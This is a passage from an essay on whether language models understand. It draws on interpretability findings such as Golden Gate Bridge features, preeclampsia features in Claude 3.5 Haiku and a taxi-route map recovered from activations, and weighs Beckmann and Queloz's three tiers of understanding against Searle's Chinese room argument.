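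Some of the explanations contained what the researchers call *machine-only synonyms*, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but affect the model as the new word does. This is some of the best evidence that human words can fit a model badly, since even a word that works may mislead the people who read it. New words avoid false associations, but they don't solve the problem of choosing examples. If every example of flattery is also long, the model may learn the new word as "long", just as a probe for coffee may instead detect hot drinks. Searle would add that a new word is another meaningless symbol with rules for its use.

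### Three tiers of understanding

Not everyone thinks that explaining the mechanism leaves understanding out. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some of the mechanisms researchers have found are themselves a kind of understanding, which consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures.
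2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to one another in ways that match facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball.
3. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of memorized facts with a rule that covers them all. Small networks that learn modular addition often memorize their examples first and only much later start getting new sums right. They become simpler inside as they do so.

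A medical example shows why the second tier might matter to a doctor. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs. When prompted for one more symptom to ask about, the model suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms in the prompt had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

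Queloz and Beckmann argue that a doctor can't avoid asking what such a model understands. Even if she spoke only of pattern-matching, she would have to separate patterns that track the causes of a disease from patterns that merely track medical phrases. In their view, this is the same as the difference between understanding and parroting. They call the internal organization that deserves her trust *sound circuitry*. It has to be present, be used in the case at hand, apply to that case correctly, and control the output.

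Behavior alone is a poor guide to what a network has learned. One network trained on taxi routes sometimes made turns that were impossible in Manhattan, which suggested that it had no proper map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the mistakes to the part that tracks the taxi's position. Conversely, a model that classified film reviews reliably did so partly by using the actors' names.

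Their later paper also complicates the three tiers. A model may use several mechanisms for one task, some of them crude, and a different set may take over when researchers disable the first. So finding that one good circuit is inactive doesn't show that the model has stopped understanding. Claude's rough estimate of 92 is half of a method that works, so it isn't a sign of failure either.

Searle could accept all of these findings. He says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business", but he presumably trusted the adding machine. He might say that a doctor needs to know whether the model gets its answers in a reliable way, and can find out without supposing that it understands disease. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that this reliability is most of what they mean by "understanding". They say they are redesigning the concept for machines,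 so part of the disagreement is about who may use the word.

Queloz and Beckmann define circuitry as sound only "under an independently warranted interpretation" of its states. The preeclampsia features therefore count as tracking the disease only if we are already justified in saying they are about preeclampsia. The mechanism can support that interpretation if the features connect to the right symptoms and lead to the right questions. But the Chinese room also has connections of this kind, such as the link in Schank's restaurant script between burned hamburgers and customers who leave without paying.
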